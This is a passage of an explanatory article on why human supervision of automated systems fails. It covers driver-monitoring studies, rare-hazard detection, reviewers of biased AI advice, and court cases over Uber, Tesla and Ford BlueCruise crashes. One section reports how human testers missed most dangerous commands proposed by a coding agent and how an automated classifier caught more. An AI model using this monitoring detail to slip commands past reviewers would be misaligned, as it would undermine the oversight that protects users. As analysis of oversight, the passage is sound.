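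The drivers hadn't missed the start of the hazard, so they probably needed the extra half second to work out again what was happening on the road. That delay cut the time left for braking or steering from 1 second to half a second. A monitor that responds only after 5 continuous seconds of looking away wouldn't respond to a glance until it had lasted three times as long as those already linked to more collisions.

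### How drivers adapt to attention reminders

People own cars for years, so a laboratory session of an hour or two may be too short to show how their habits change. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab lent cars to volunteers for a month to look for such changes.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At the time, Autopilot checked drivers' attention only by measuring torque on the steering wheel. In just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 attention reminders, or about one every three miles. Roughly half the time, they had at least one hand on the wheel but were not moving it enough for the sensor to register.

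According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the rate of first reminders rose by 26 percent between the first week and the fourth, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64 percent. Video showed the drivers looking away, taking both hands off the wheel and doing other things more often in the seconds around each reminder, so the fall in escalated warnings did not mean they were becoming more attentive. They had learned how long they could ignore the road and what small movement would stop the warning.

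These results are partly encouraging because they show that reminders with consequences change behavior. Only 72 sequences of reminders went beyond the first, and 16 of those ended with the driver locked out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts. But drivers learned to do what the sensor measured. The sample of 14 people, 12 of them men, is too small to show how common each habit is among Tesla owners, and the researchers examined only the periods around reminders.

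A parallel study covered 29 people driving a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Drivers in all three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than without it. In two groups, these distractions became more common in the second half of the month. Drivers in the third group, who had the newest software and drove a lot on highways, were distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout the month.

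The drivers chose when to switch the system on, and may have done so on easy stretches of highway where they would have been more distracted anyway. That could explain some of the difference from manual driving, but it explains the increase over the month less convincingly. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier study that found the same trend. By the end of a month with Pilot Assist, drivers seemed disengaged more than twice as often as at first.

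### Why people miss rare hazards

In the field studies, people looked less as they got used to the automation. When hazards are rare, people also become worse at detecting them when they do look. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed people dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard the driver would have to respond to. They varied only how often a hazard appeared.

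Participants missed 18.2 percent of the hazards when half of the clips contained one, and 39.7 percent when 4 percent of clips did. In a later experiment with different participants, the miss rate was 36.6 percent when one clip in ten contained a hazard and 56.9 percent when one in a hundred did. The NTSB cited the last figure, rounded to 57 percent, when it explained why the San Antonio driver's brief glances at the road were not enough.

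How often someone misses a hazard in this kind of test depends on their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell a hazard from an ordinary scene, and their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they report one. As hazards became rarer, sensitivity hardly changed but the criterion became stricter, so false alarms fell from 8.6 percent of the harmless clips to 1.4 percent.

A stricter criterion is not simply carelessness. In the standard theory, an ideal observer should report a hazard only if the evidence is at least β times more likely with a hazard than without one, where

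$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

and *p* is the proportion of clips with a hazard. If both errors cost the same, β is 1 when half of the clips contain a hazard and 24 when 4 percent do. With the sensitivity that the researchers measured, someone who wanted only to give as many correct answers as possible would have missed about half of the hazards at 4 percent. The participants did somewhat better than that.

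On the road, though, a miss can kill someone, while a false alarm usually takes only a moment's attention. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the same calculation gives a best miss rate of about 18 percent, with false alarms on about 5 percent of the harmless clips. People's criterion may therefore be much too strict for driving, even if it suits a test that counts every error equally.

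Half of the participants in the later experiment read that "if you don't find it often, you often don't find it", along with an instruction to look for the rare hazards, but they did no better than the others. A follow-up, *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, found that people reported dangerous events more often than mild ones, but reported fewer at every level of danger when hazards were rare.

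The 57 percent figure best fits the case the NTSB used it for, a driver who looks up briefly and doesn't expect to see anything. It shouldn't be read as the rate at which supervising drivers miss hazards. Participants watched clips at home on a computer, with no automation involved, and a driver who keeps watching has far more than a third of a second to see a hazard. At the 1 percent rate, each of the 32 participants saw only five hazards.

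### When a more reliable machine still reduces harm

A more reliable machine reduces harm even if its supervisor misses a larger share of its failures, as long as the machine's failure rate falls by a larger factor than the supervisor's miss rate rises.

The dashcam results pass this test easily:

| Clips with a hazard | Hazards missed | Missed hazards per 1,000 clips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.2% | 91 |
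| 10% | 36.6% | 37 |
| 4% | 39.7% | 16 |
| 1% | 56.9% | 6 |

Hazards became 50 times rarer, but the miss rate only tripled, so the total number of misses fell by about 94 percent.

Because the miss rate cannot exceed 100 percent, a supervisor who misses 28 percent of failures, as on the Volvo track, can become at most 3.6 times worse. If the machine then fails less than 28 percent as often as before, the number of uncaught failures must fall, however inattentive the supervisor becomes. A supervisor who misses very few failures can become many times worse, which can outweigh a large improvement in the machine. For example, if a system fails 100 times per million miles and its supervisor misses 1 percent, one failure goes uncaught. If an update cuts the failures to 20 but the supervisor relaxes and misses 10 percent, two go uncaught, twice as many as before.

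These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the risk is greatest when a system works well enough for people to stop watching and still fails often enough to hurt someone. People tend to stay alert if it fails more often than that, and they are hardly needed if it almost never fails. A company could pass through this dangerous stage even if every update improved its system.

The calculation also assumes that people use the system as much as before and in the same places, and that the remaining failures are no worse and no harder to notice. Carmakers usually extend a better system to more roads, so total harm can rise even if harm per mile falls. Fewer uncaught failures also doesn't establish that the car is safer than one driven by an attentive human, who makes different mistakes.

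### Decisions without a deadline of seconds

Unlike a driver, who may have only seconds to react, an office reviewer has time to reread the file and ask a colleague. But reviewers don't necessarily use that time, and having it doesn't make rare errors easier to find. Radiologists can study a mammogram for as long as their workload allows, yet screening misses around 20 or 30 percent of breast cancers, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. The article suggests that about half of those misses may happen because cancers are rare among the images.

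In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The recommendations came from either a generic AI that discriminated or an AI programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. The fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality.

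In an earlier summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2024), the Centre's policy design team, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", so they were not blindly obeying it. The two findings are compatible because people can reject a lot of advice without rejecting the bad advice more often than the good. In that case, they replace some of the machine's decisions with their own, which may also be biased, rather than filtering out discrimination. EU Policy Lab's later *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) accordingly argues for going beyond human checks.

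In a University of Washington hiring experiment, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI advice and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, their choices came to resemble the advice. These participants relied on the machine too much, while those in the European study often ignored it, but neither group reliably corrected its bias.

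Part of the reason is probably that discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, while a reviewer sees one file at a time, and each rejection could look reasonable on its own. If an AI recommends 60 percent of the men and 50 percent of the equally qualified women, someone who kept a perfect tally would need nearly 400 comparable cases of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual standard of statistical significance. A report comparing the AI's decisions across groups would help reviewers in a way that more time with each file wouldn't.

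Reviewers sometimes catch errors. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers cite child welfare experts in the UK who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. Such experts may be able to check the advice against information about a family that the algorithm lacks. In the researchers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

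### Approving the actions of AI agents

Supervising AI agents is a newer kind of oversight. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, writes software and can run commands and change files on the user's computer. By default, it used to need the user's approval before doing either, and the user could take as long as they liked to respond.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests and announces that automated review will replace most of them for many users. The approval rate alone doesn't show that people are failing to check, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent.

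A test by Anthropic is better evidence because it included commands known to be dangerous. Hyrax, a software company's blog, reports that the human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6 percent). They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had already called this decline "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

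But fatigue can explain only a small part of the misses, because people missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even at the start. Some probably couldn't tell what a command would do, and others may not have read it. Testers have less to lose than someone whose own files are at risk, so real users might do better. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it says customers in auto mode get more work done.

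Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. Plans are longer, but they come up less often and describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. Users probably reject many of these plans because they have changed their minds about the work, not because they have spotted a danger. Still, the rejections show that the same people don't approve everything automatically, and that they engage more with decisions they can understand and have reason to care about.

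A heavy workload can create a deadline even when the task itself has none. A reviewer with 200 files to finish in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. Incentives also favor approval, since approving lets the work continue, while an objection takes time and often needs a justification. The evidence for the effect of incentives is weaker than for the effect of rarity, because these studies did not isolate what reviewers stood to gain or lose.

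### What improved detection

Warnings that drivers could hear or feel helped most reliably. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, drivers took control 1.41 seconds faster with such a warning than with a purely visual one, although only a handful of studies made the comparison. Practice also helped, as people took control a full second faster the second time they faced a takeover in an experiment. This supports letting drivers experience a failure on a track or in a simulator before they meet one on the road, though it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

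A machine can warn people only about failures it can detect. People may still cope with other failures if they can predict them. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognize situations that the automation could not handle. The drivers changed where they looked as such a situation approached, and they took over sooner than when the failure was unpredictable. The Volvo drivers had also heard about their system's limits, but they had little time to connect the obstacle with what they had learned.

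Feedback made a large difference in the dashcam experiments. The participants who missed 39.7 percent of the rare hazards had been told after every clip whether their answer was right. A group that got no such feedback missed 26.6 percent, hardly more than when hazards were common. A third group, told only about the hazards they had missed, missed 25.6 percent. People seem to stop reporting hazards because they are told over and over that there was nothing there, and a supervising driver gets much the same feedback from every uneventful mile.

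An office could apply these findings by planting known errors among the files, so that errors are more common, and telling reviewers which ones they missed. These studies didn't test that in an office, and planting errors would be hard to do safely on a road.

The biggest improvement came from having another machine do the checking. In Anthropic's test, an automated classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, and it did as well late in a session as at the start. If the human testers had then reviewed everything the classifier let through, at their usual catch rate they would have stopped about 16 of the remaining 116.

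## Criminal cases against the supervising humans

Prosecutors have charged the supervising human in at least four fatal US crashes. The experiments measured how often people fail at supervision, but a criminal court has to decide whether one person's failure was bad enough to punish.

| Crash | Main charge | Outcome or latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 (Uber test car) | Negligent homicide | Guilty plea to endangerment in 2023, three years' supervised probation |
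| Gardena, California, 2019 (Tesla Autopilot) | Vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence | No-contest plea, two years' probation |
| Philadelphia, 2024 (Ford BlueCruise) | Homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence | No trial date as of March 2026 |
| Katy, Texas, 2026 (Tesla Full Self-Driving) | Manslaughter | Awaiting a hearing as of July 2026 |

### Recklessness and criminal negligence

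Most US states distinguish two kinds of fault in unintended killings. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a criminally negligent person fails to notice one. Both require a gross deviation from how a reasonable person would act in the same situation. An ordinary lapse may be enough for a civil suit, but it isn't a crime. Manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, and negligent homicide in Arizona requires criminal negligence.

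Under these tests, a jury can consider to some extent whether the supervisory task was feasible. It could decide that a reasonable supervisor's attention would also have lapsed, or that even an attentive supervisor could not have prevented the death.

Few people can watch a reliable machine closely for hours. In practice, prosecutors can often avoid this issue by pointing to an earlier choice that almost anyone could have made differently, such as drinking or picking up a phone. The jury then doesn't have to consider how hard the monitoring was.

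The driver in the San Antonio BlueCruise crash would be harder to prosecute, because he appeared sober and was only glancing at directions on the car's screen.

### The decision not to charge Uber

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which covers Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to neighboring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 Yavapai's county attorney replied in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She wrote that her office had reviewed all the evidence thoroughly, but she gave no reasons for her conclusion.

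Polk was more tentative about the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. The Tempe police had called the crash "entirely avoidable" and calculated that Vasquez could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Elaine Herzberg if she had been watching, according to Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022). Polk thought the collision video probably did not show events accurately, and she recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, given the speed and the lighting.

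That analysis would cover whether Herzberg was visible in time, but not how well anyone watches the road after dozens of uneventful trips. Human-error specialist Marc Green complains on his site Visual Expert that the police report ignored how much worse people perform when they supervise a self-driving car than when they drive.

Clearing Uber also removed the conflict of interest, so Polk returned the case to Maricopa County. In August 2020 a grand jury there indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty. Wired reported that she faced four to eight years in prison.

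### Which phone Vasquez was looking at

Records from the streaming service Hulu show that Vasquez's personal phone began playing the talent show *The Voice* after 9:16 p.m. and stopped at 9:59, a minute after the crash. The records don't show where the phone was or whether she was looking at it.

A detective told the grand jury that she was watching the show. He said the cabin video showed her looking toward her right knee at least 166 times, sometimes smiling or laughing. Her lawyers replied in *Demand For Dismissal* (Kratter and Morrison, 2022) that her personal phone was on the passenger seat and that she was only listening to the show, which Uber allowed. They said the phone by her knee was her work phone, on which Uber required her to follow a constant stream of messages from headquarters.

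This differs from what Vasquez said in 2018, when she gave two accounts and did not mention a phone by her knee in either. Wired reported that she first told police she'd had only her work phone in the car. She later told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse behind her and her work phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been checking Uber's tablet before she looked up.

The changes damage her credibility, but her lawyers' best evidence was the cabin video, which did not depend on her word. The work phone had a black case and the personal phone a gold one, and they said the difference was obvious in the video. They also said prosecutors never rebutted this and replied only that she could present her version at trial. She later took a plea deal, so no jury decided which phone it was.

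She was looking away from the road on both accounts, but watching television would have broken a rule, while reading messages that Uber required her to read would have been part of the job as Uber designed it. Uber's ban on hand-held phones in the driver's seat counts against her lawyers' version, unless the company made an exception for work messages.

### The standard for judging an operator

In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Kratter and Morrison also argued that prosecutors had let the grand jury compare Vasquez with the driver of an ordinary car. They said the right comparison was with another person monitoring an automated car.

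This argument is serious because the NTSB had called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and behavior typical of people doing the job is hard to call a gross deviation. However, a reasonable person is not the same as an average one, so a jury can find common behavior unreasonable.

The argument is also much stronger if she was reading work messages than if she was watching a show. Flavio Beltran, an operator Uber had fired for taking a photo with his phone on the job, rejected any comparison with his own lapse. He told Wired that what she did was "like going above and beyond not doing your job".

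On July 28, 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. Newsday (2023) reported that the offense was an "undesignated" felony, which the court could reduce to a misdemeanor if she completed probation.

In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. It requires a more blameworthy state of mind than negligent homicide, but prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant caused a death. That suited a case where experts disagreed about whether an attentive operator could have saved Herzberg.

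At the hearing, Albert Morrison, one of Vasquez's lawyers, said that Uber had failed to take steps to prevent the crash. With no second employee in the car, he said, it was "not a question of if but when" something like this would happen. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. But the job also included taking notes, which Uber had assigned to the remaining operator when it removed the second one.

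### The Gardena Autopilot case

On December 29, 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. In October 2021 Los Angeles County prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the US charged with a felony over a fatal crash in which the driver was using partial automation.

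An attentive driver could very probably have prevented this crash. A car going 74 mph can stop in about 68 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s², and a driver leaving a freeway has reason to expect intersections. A Tesla engineer testified that there had been no braking, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

Riad pleaded no contest, which let the court convict him without an admission of guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison, but in June 2023 he received two years of probation, with 90 days of house arrest, 100 hours of community service and 31 days of work service. In December, the same week as the Autopilot recall, the court ordered him to pay just over $23,000 in restitution, according to Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023).

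Because of the plea, there was no trial to examine how far Autopilot had contributed to the crash. The conviction means that using Autopilot did not excuse him, but it leaves open whether Tesla should have let the system operate on a road with traffic lights. The recall did not confine Autopilot to controlled-access highways. A lawyer for Alcazar Lopez's family told Fortune that a recall that did so would probably have prevented the crash.

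In the Associated Press article *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, agreed both that people who fail to control a two-ton vehicle should answer for it and that there was no evidence Riad meant to kill anyone. He also thought one could argue that Tesla's engineers should have known drivers would trust the system too much.

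Other experts saw the charges as a warning to drivers not to rely on such systems. The warning may stop some drivers from picking up a phone, but it will have less effect on a driver who believes he is watching the road.

### The Philadelphia BlueCruise case

The driver in the Philadelphia crash, which killed two men beside a broken-down car, surrendered in September 2024. NBC Philadelphia (2024) listed nine charges, including homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence, homicide by vehicle, involuntary manslaughter, tampering with evidence and prohibited texting. In late March 2026 the case was still pending with no trial date, according to Newsday (2026).

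Her lawyer responded that, under Pennsylvania law, a court must find that the driver's intoxication was the cause, according to the Associated Press' *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E* (2024). The time margin could therefore matter at trial. If another car hid the stopped vehicles until shortly before impact, even a sober driver might not have been able to stop from her speed, and the defense could argue that alcohol made no difference.

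Prosecutors could reply that she was speeding through a work zone, and that an attentive driver at the speed limit would have had a realistic chance of stopping. The separate charge of homicide by vehicle does not depend on alcohol, so they might win a conviction based on her speed even if they could not prove that drinking caused the deaths. BlueCruise is unlikely to help her defense much, since the law requires a driver to be sober whether or not the car is steering.

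### Katy, where the driver overrode the system

In the Katy crash, the evidence so far suggests that the driver intervened when he should have left the car alone. He told police that his Model 3 was in Full Self-Driving mode and that he had changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out", according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). According to the arrest affidavit, his top speed was 73 mph, with no braking in the last minute. The affidavit also states that he denied having felt ill and had no alcohol or common street drugs in his system.

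The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirms that he had engaged the system. But the car's data show that he then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator on a street with a 30 mph limit. The street ended at an intersection where he had to turn right, but the car continued straight into the house.

Drivers sometimes need this power, for example to accelerate out of the path of a truck that the software has missed. But a driver who is wrong can also override the software. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that Full Self-Driving "drives slowly through neighborhood streets". If that is true, the car would probably have been much safer that evening without the driver's override. Carmakers could limit full acceleration toward a building, but they would need to be confident that the sensors had not mistaken an open road for a wall.

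Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on July 1, and Covering Katy News reported later that month that he was in jail with bond set at $150,000 and a hearing scheduled for August 10. To prove recklessness, prosecutors need to show why he pressed the accelerator. The charge would fit well if he floored it to make the car go faster, but mistaking it for the brake would look more like negligence, and if he was unconscious, he may not have committed a voluntary act.

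The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reported that investigators found searches on the driver's phone such as "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The searches suggest he was impatient with the system, but they don't show what he was doing when he pressed the pedal. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

### Why companies are harder to prosecute

Five days before the Tempe crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, warned company executives and lawyers by email that some of the car operators seemed poorly trained and were damaging cars nearly every other day. Wired reported that he urged Uber to put a second operator back in each car and said a much smaller fleet would make an accident significantly less likely.

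The email could have helped prove recklessness, because it shows that senior people had heard about the risk. But prosecutors would also have had to show that those people consciously disregarded it, which is difficult when they had only five days to respond.

Many states will convict a company of a serious crime only if its board or a senior manager committed, authorized or recklessly tolerated the conduct. At Uber, nobody was responsible for considering the braking and staffing decisions together, which makes it harder to find one person who knew enough to be guilty.

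Causation is another difficulty, because a jury may see the operator's lapse seconds before the crash as the real cause, rather than decisions the company made months earlier. It's also easier to explain to a jury that someone was looking at a phone than that a company's risk assessment was inadequate, especially in a state that had set almost no rules for testing.

Investigators may need the company's help to understand the evidence. Uber's software was proprietary, and Robert Sumwalt, the former NTSB chairman, told Wired that everyone needed Uber to share its findings. Vasquez's lawyers accused Uber of steering the police investigation toward her. They had an interest in making that accusation, but an Uber insider had also warned a detective in a recorded call not to trust the company to be fully forthcoming.

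Companies are easier to hold liable in civil cases than in criminal ones. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash. When the daughter sued Arizona for negligence, the state argued that Uber was "vicariously liable" for Vasquez, meaning that an employer is legally responsible for an employee's fault even if the employer did nothing wrong.

Prosecutors sometimes charge vehicle companies. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide in the deaths of three teenagers whose Pinto caught fire in a crash. In 2024 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, admitted giving federal regulators a false report about a San Francisco crash in which one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The charge concerned the report, not the car's driving, and prosecutors could prove it by comparing what Cruise wrote with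 what it knew.

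## Benavides v. Tesla and other civil cases

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a carmaker, while a criminal court decides whether each defendant is guilty. On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla* to a driver who had been reaching for his phone and 33 percent to Tesla, which it ordered to pay about $243 million. According to Insurance Journal, this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

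### The crash in Key Largo

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home from Boca Raton to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was on the phone with an airline, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. On Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road, he dropped the phone and reached to the floor for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at about 62 mph. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured.

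McGee told the 911 operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later agreed that if he had been watching the road, he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), a distance he would cover in 11.0 seconds at 62 mph. To stop in time, he had to begin full braking at 8 m/s² 1.7 seconds before impact, which left him about 9.3 seconds to react. Both sides accepted that a driver who was supervising properly could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

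### What pressing the accelerator did

Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on this road, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator lightly, never using more than 20 percent of the pedal's travel. The car kept steering itself, and according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), both sides agreed that Autopilot stayed on to some degree.

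After a driver has overridden a Tesla's cruise control with the accelerator for six seconds, the car displays a message that the cruise control will not brake. McGee's car displayed this message 66 seconds before the crash. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the automatic emergency braking, and the court did not settle this before trial.

The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but its emergency braking did not activate and its collision warning did not sound. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) said this detection ran in a "shadow mode", which gathered data for future features and could not operate the brakes. It said emergency braking in 2019 was designed to respond only to the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane, whereas the Tahoe was off the road and side-on. If so, the car probably would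 not have braked for the Tahoe even if McGee's foot had been off the pedal.

The pedal's clearest effect was on speed. At 45 mph, the car would have taken 38 percent longer to cover the same distance, giving McGee more time to look up, and it would have hit the Tahoe with about half the energy.

Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact. By then, even instant full braking would have been slightly too late to stop the car.

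### The claims against Tesla

Benavides's estate and Angulo brought four claims against Tesla, and Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two before trial. WSHB, a law firm, explains that the manufacturing defect claim failed because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. The negligent misrepresentation claim failed because Tesla owed the victims no direct duty that could support it.

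The remaining claims were defective design and failure to warn. Both were strict-liability claims, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove that Tesla had been careless. Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and not using that design made the product not reasonably safe. Juries must consider the state of the art at the time the company made the product, not at the time of trial.

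The plaintiffs alleged three design defects.

| Alleged defect | What the plaintiffs wanted | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not intended for | Geofencing, which blocks a feature outside mapped areas | In 2019 only one car had it, the Cadillac CT6, whose system was hands-free |
| The car checked for hands on the wheel | A camera facing the driver | Only four cars had one |
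| Emergency braking ignored hazards outside the lane | Braking for such hazards | No car did this, and false alarms could cause other crashes |

Tesla had a strong case on emergency braking. It said its tests showed that none of the top-rated 2019 cars could have avoided this crash. The plaintiffs' expert, Alan Moore, also conceded before trial that he had never conclusively said the emergency braking should have activated.

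Tesla's case on geofencing was weaker, because the car let McGee use Autosteer on a road that the manual ruled out. Tesla argued that its system relied on cameras and lane markings rather than maps. But the car already distinguished Card Sound Road from a highway by limiting the cruise speed to 45 mph, so Tesla could presumably have blocked Autosteer there.

It is less clear that this would have saved Benavides. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee could have sped and reached for his phone without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in cars without it. But a driver who has to steer has more reason to leave a phone on the floor. The jury had to judge how likely McGee would have been to leave it there, which no test could have established.

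### Twenty-three lockouts in three months

The evidence on driver monitoring was worse for Tesla. If a driver ignored enough warnings, Autopilot locked the driver out, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. Shifting into park and back into drive ended the lockout, so he often pulled over, did this and resumed using Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the trip that ended in the crash, and one more warning chime would have triggered another.

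Tesla pointed out that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds, and argued that he, not the car, was therefore in control. But he was looking for a phone on the floor during at least part of that time. The NTSB had warned in 2017 that drivers can hold the wheel without watching the road, as McGee did.

Tesla could also have made the lockout longer without adding a camera. Mary Cummings, another expert for the plaintiffs, said that under the rules Tesla introduced with its 2023 recall, McGee would "probably" have been suspended from Autopilot that day. Tesla called both experts' opinions speculation. Still, its argument about the state of the art in 2019 is a weak response on the lockout's length, because the company was already counting strikeouts and chose how long each one lasted.

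### The warnings McGee did not read

The failure-to-warn claim was harder to prove. McGee admitted that he knew it was his job to watch the road and respond to stop signs. Tesla said that he had never read the manual, and that under Florida precedent an inadequate warning cannot have caused an injury if the person never read it. The plaintiffs replied that the manual was available only on the car's touchscreen, and that Musk's public statements undercut its warnings.

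McGee knew that the car would not stop for signs, but he testified that he thought it would stop for a parked car. Many of the high-trust drivers on Volvo's test track had a similar expectation when they hit an obstacle in plain view.

### The 2016 advertisement

The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's marketing had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much. The summary-judgment order quotes a Tesla commercial from before McGee bought his car: "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." The commercial added that he was not doing anything and that the car was driving itself. Tesla had staged parts of the commercial, which Marquette University dates to 2016, and a Tesla car crashed during filming.

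There was no evidence that McGee had seen it. He said that Musk's claims had not influenced his decision to buy the car, though he had probably watched videos about its features, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. Cummings acknowledged that she had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users. Tesla had commissioned a survey in Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself.

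The commercial is therefore weak evidence of why McGee looked down. It could still matter under the consumer-expectations test, which concerns ordinary buyers rather than one driver. Bloom allowed statements about Autopilot in general for this reason but excluded those clearly about the future. Tesla complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers repeatedly ignored that limit at trial.

Two days before the crash, Musk predicted that human intervention would make Tesla's cars less safe by the next year at the latest. He also said that Autopilot would need to check for hands on the wheel for at least another six months or so.

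The commercial is also hard to reconcile with Tesla's defence. It presented the person in the driver's seat as a legal formality, but Tesla argued in court that the driver was the only cause of the crash.

### How the jury built the award

The jury first set the full amount of compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the harm to the victims, and then divided the fault. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that the full amount included $59 million for the pain and suffering of Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo.

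| | Full amount | Tesla's 33 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | | $242.6 million |

McGee's 67 percent came to $86.4 million, which Tesla did not have to pay. He had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum.

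This division of fault is the main difference from the criminal cases. Prosecutors can charge several people over one death, but a criminal court does not assign each of them a percentage of the guilt. When a driver takes a plea deal, as Vasquez and Riad did, a jury may never consider the carmaker's or employer's part in the crash. In the Key Largo case, the jury could accept everything Tesla proved about McGee's recklessness and still hold the company partly responsible for a system that he could keep using after 23 strikeouts. Civil plaintiffs also face a lower standard of proof, the balance of probabilities rather than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

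The percentages are less precise than they look, because no formula exists for comparing a driver's glance at the floor with a design decision made years earlier. Tesla argued that even if it bore some fault, McGee's share should have been much closer to 100 percent.

Punitive damages are closer to criminal law because their purpose is to punish. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which the state's courts compare to the conduct needed for criminal manslaughter. The jury therefore judged Tesla by a test similar to the one for manslaughter, though with a lower standard of proof, whereas prosecutors never asked a jury to apply the criminal test to Uber.

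Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million, much less than it was later ordered to pay. If the appeal court removed the punitive damages, Tesla would owe $42.6 million, which is less than the settlement would have cost.

### The appeal

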